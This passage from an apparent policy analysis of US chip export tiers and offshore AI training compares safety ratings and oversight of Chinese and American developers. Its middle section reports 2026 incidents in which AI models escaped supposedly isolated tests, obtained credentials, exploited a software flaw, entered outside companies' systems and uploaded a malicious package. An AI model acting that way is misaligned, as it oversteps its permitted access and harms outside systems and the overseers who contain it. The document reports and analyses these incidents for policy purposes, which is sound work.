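Ratings of companies' safety practices support the same conclusion. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns for stricter AI regulation, asks a panel of experts to grade developers using public documents and survey answers. In its *AI Safety Index* of July 2025, Anthropic received the best grade, a C+, while DeepSeek and Zhipu AI both failed. In the December edition, which used 35 indicators, DeepSeek and Zhipu AI rose to a D and Alibaba got a D-minus. Meta and xAI also got a D, so the grades did not divide neatly between American and Chinese companies.

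Companies score well on the index mostly by publishing safety plans and test results. Chinese developers publish less, and the institute acknowledges that binding rules at home give them less reason to write voluntary policies. A low grade is good evidence that outsiders can't check a company's precautions, but weaker evidence that the company takes none.

A bigger problem for the question of leakage is that much of this evidence concerns developers not known to have moved their training abroad. DeepSeek kept training in China, and where Moonshot trained Kimi K3 is not public. Alibaba and ByteDance have the best-documented offshore training, but the index covers only Alibaba. Both companies' best models are general-purpose systems near the Chinese frontier, so it is fair to assume that they carry risks similar to those of their Chinese rivals. But much of what companies run on rented chips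 is probably harmless. INF Tech, the start-up that rented chips in Indonesia, was building models for finance and science.

### American models in other companies' systems

In 2026 several American laboratories disclosed that their own models had broken into outside systems. These serious accidents suggest that a trusted location does not make AI development safe.

In July, OpenAI said that some of its most capable models, running with reduced safeguards, had escaped a test environment the company believed was isolated. According to Woodward and Rogoyski, the models obtained credentials, found a previously unknown software flaw and reached the live systems of Hugging Face, a separate company. Between July 30 and September 9, Anthropic disclosed four incidents in which Claude models entered real systems during security tests. Its report, *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*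 (2026), explains that testers had told the models they were in a simulation, but a configuration error had connected them to the internet. One model uploaded a malicious package to a public software repository. CNN and The Indian Express reported similar admissions by Meta and Google.

Woodward and Rogoyski argue that OpenAI's models did what people had told them to do and had not "gone rogue," as is commonly said. They blame the people who removed the safeguards and did not properly isolate the test. Anthropic, by contrast, judged its own models' behavior misaligned because they had discounted evidence that their surroundings were real and pursued their tasks recklessly, though it found no attempt to hide what they had done. Anthropic had the fullest records of its four cases, so its account deserves weight even though it was assessing itself. Both explanations can be true, since better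 isolation would have prevented the break-ins and more careful models would have stopped.

All of these companies are headquartered in the United States, which is in the top tier of every American scheme. Their access to chips did not depend on how well they contained their models. It is unclear whether the voluntary framework would have helped, because it covers the weeks before a release and these accidents happened during testing. Woodward and Rogoyski make a related complaint, that regulators pay too much attention to the terms of release and too little to how companies run and contain their models.

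The incidents don't show that American laboratories are more dangerous than Chinese ones, because companies that test for hacking ability, look for accidents and publish what they find will appear in the news more often than companies that do none of this. A Chinese laboratory that had a similar accident in a rented cluster in Malaysia might never report it, and no authority there would be looking for it.

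### What the tiers were for

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) drew the tiers to manage rivalry between states. It justified the AI Diffusion Rule as necessary to protect "U.S. national security and foreign policy interests," and CSIS's *The AI Diffusion Framework and the Foundry Due Diligence Rule* presents the rule as part of an effort to close off China's access to advanced computing. When BIS announced the November 2026 rule, it gave stopping circumvention as the aim and did not mention model safety.

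Under this rule, a Chinese company that rents 1,000 H100s in Johor to train a translation model is above the threshold, so its provider needs a license. An American company that trains the world's most capable hacking model in a data center next door needs none, and the exporter only has to report the chips. This makes sense if the aim is to keep American computing power from a rival, but not if the aim is to watch the most dangerous training runs, because the less dangerous model gets more scrutiny.

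The two aims overlap. The year's delay in the AI Diffusion Rule was intended partly to improve safety. Slowing Chinese developers may also reduce the number of companies at the frontier, which some people who worry about AI accidents would welcome for its own sake. But the tiers sort developers by nationality, which is at best a rough guide to how careful they are.

Chip controls also do not prevent some of the misuse that worries governments most. In September 2025 Anthropic detected a Chinese state-sponsored group using its coding agent against about 30 organizations, with the AI doing an estimated 80 to 90 percent of the tactical work. The group needed no advanced chips of its own because it was using an American company's model.

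### The same developer at home and in Malaysia

Suppose first that the Chinese company from the earlier example, with 2,000 H100s, trains in China. If it smuggled the chips, American officials probably don't know that the cluster exists. If it uses Huawei's chips instead, American officials may see the building on satellite images but have no records of the customer. Chinese officials can enter the site, question the staff and cut off the power, but they have no general duty to test the model until the company offers it to the Chinese public.

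In Malaysia, the cluster is well above the threshold, so from mid-February 2027 a landlord will need an American license to keep serving the company lawfully. BIS should learn from the application who the customer is, where the chips are and how many the customer uses. It can refuse the license, set conditions or threaten the landlord's future supply of chips. Malaysian officials can inspect or close the site, though they may not know the customer is there. Chinese officials lose physical control of the machines but keep their power over the company.

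Moving to Malaysia therefore makes the developer easier for the United States to oversee and slightly harder for China. Malaysia gains some power over the project, where it had none before, but does not seem to want to use it.

The American advantage was mostly potential until November 2026, because nobody had to tell BIS about large rentals, and Alibaba and ByteDance made their moves during that period. It still disappears for rentals below the threshold, where no license application names the customer. A provider that ignores the rule may also be no easier to monitor than one in China.

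Neither location gives overseers a chance to examine the model itself before release. BIS could license a compute provider to keep its Chinese customer on condition that CAISI tests the customer's largest models before they are released, but it could not impose that condition on a laboratory using Huawei's chips in Inner Mongolia. So far BIS has not announced any such condition.
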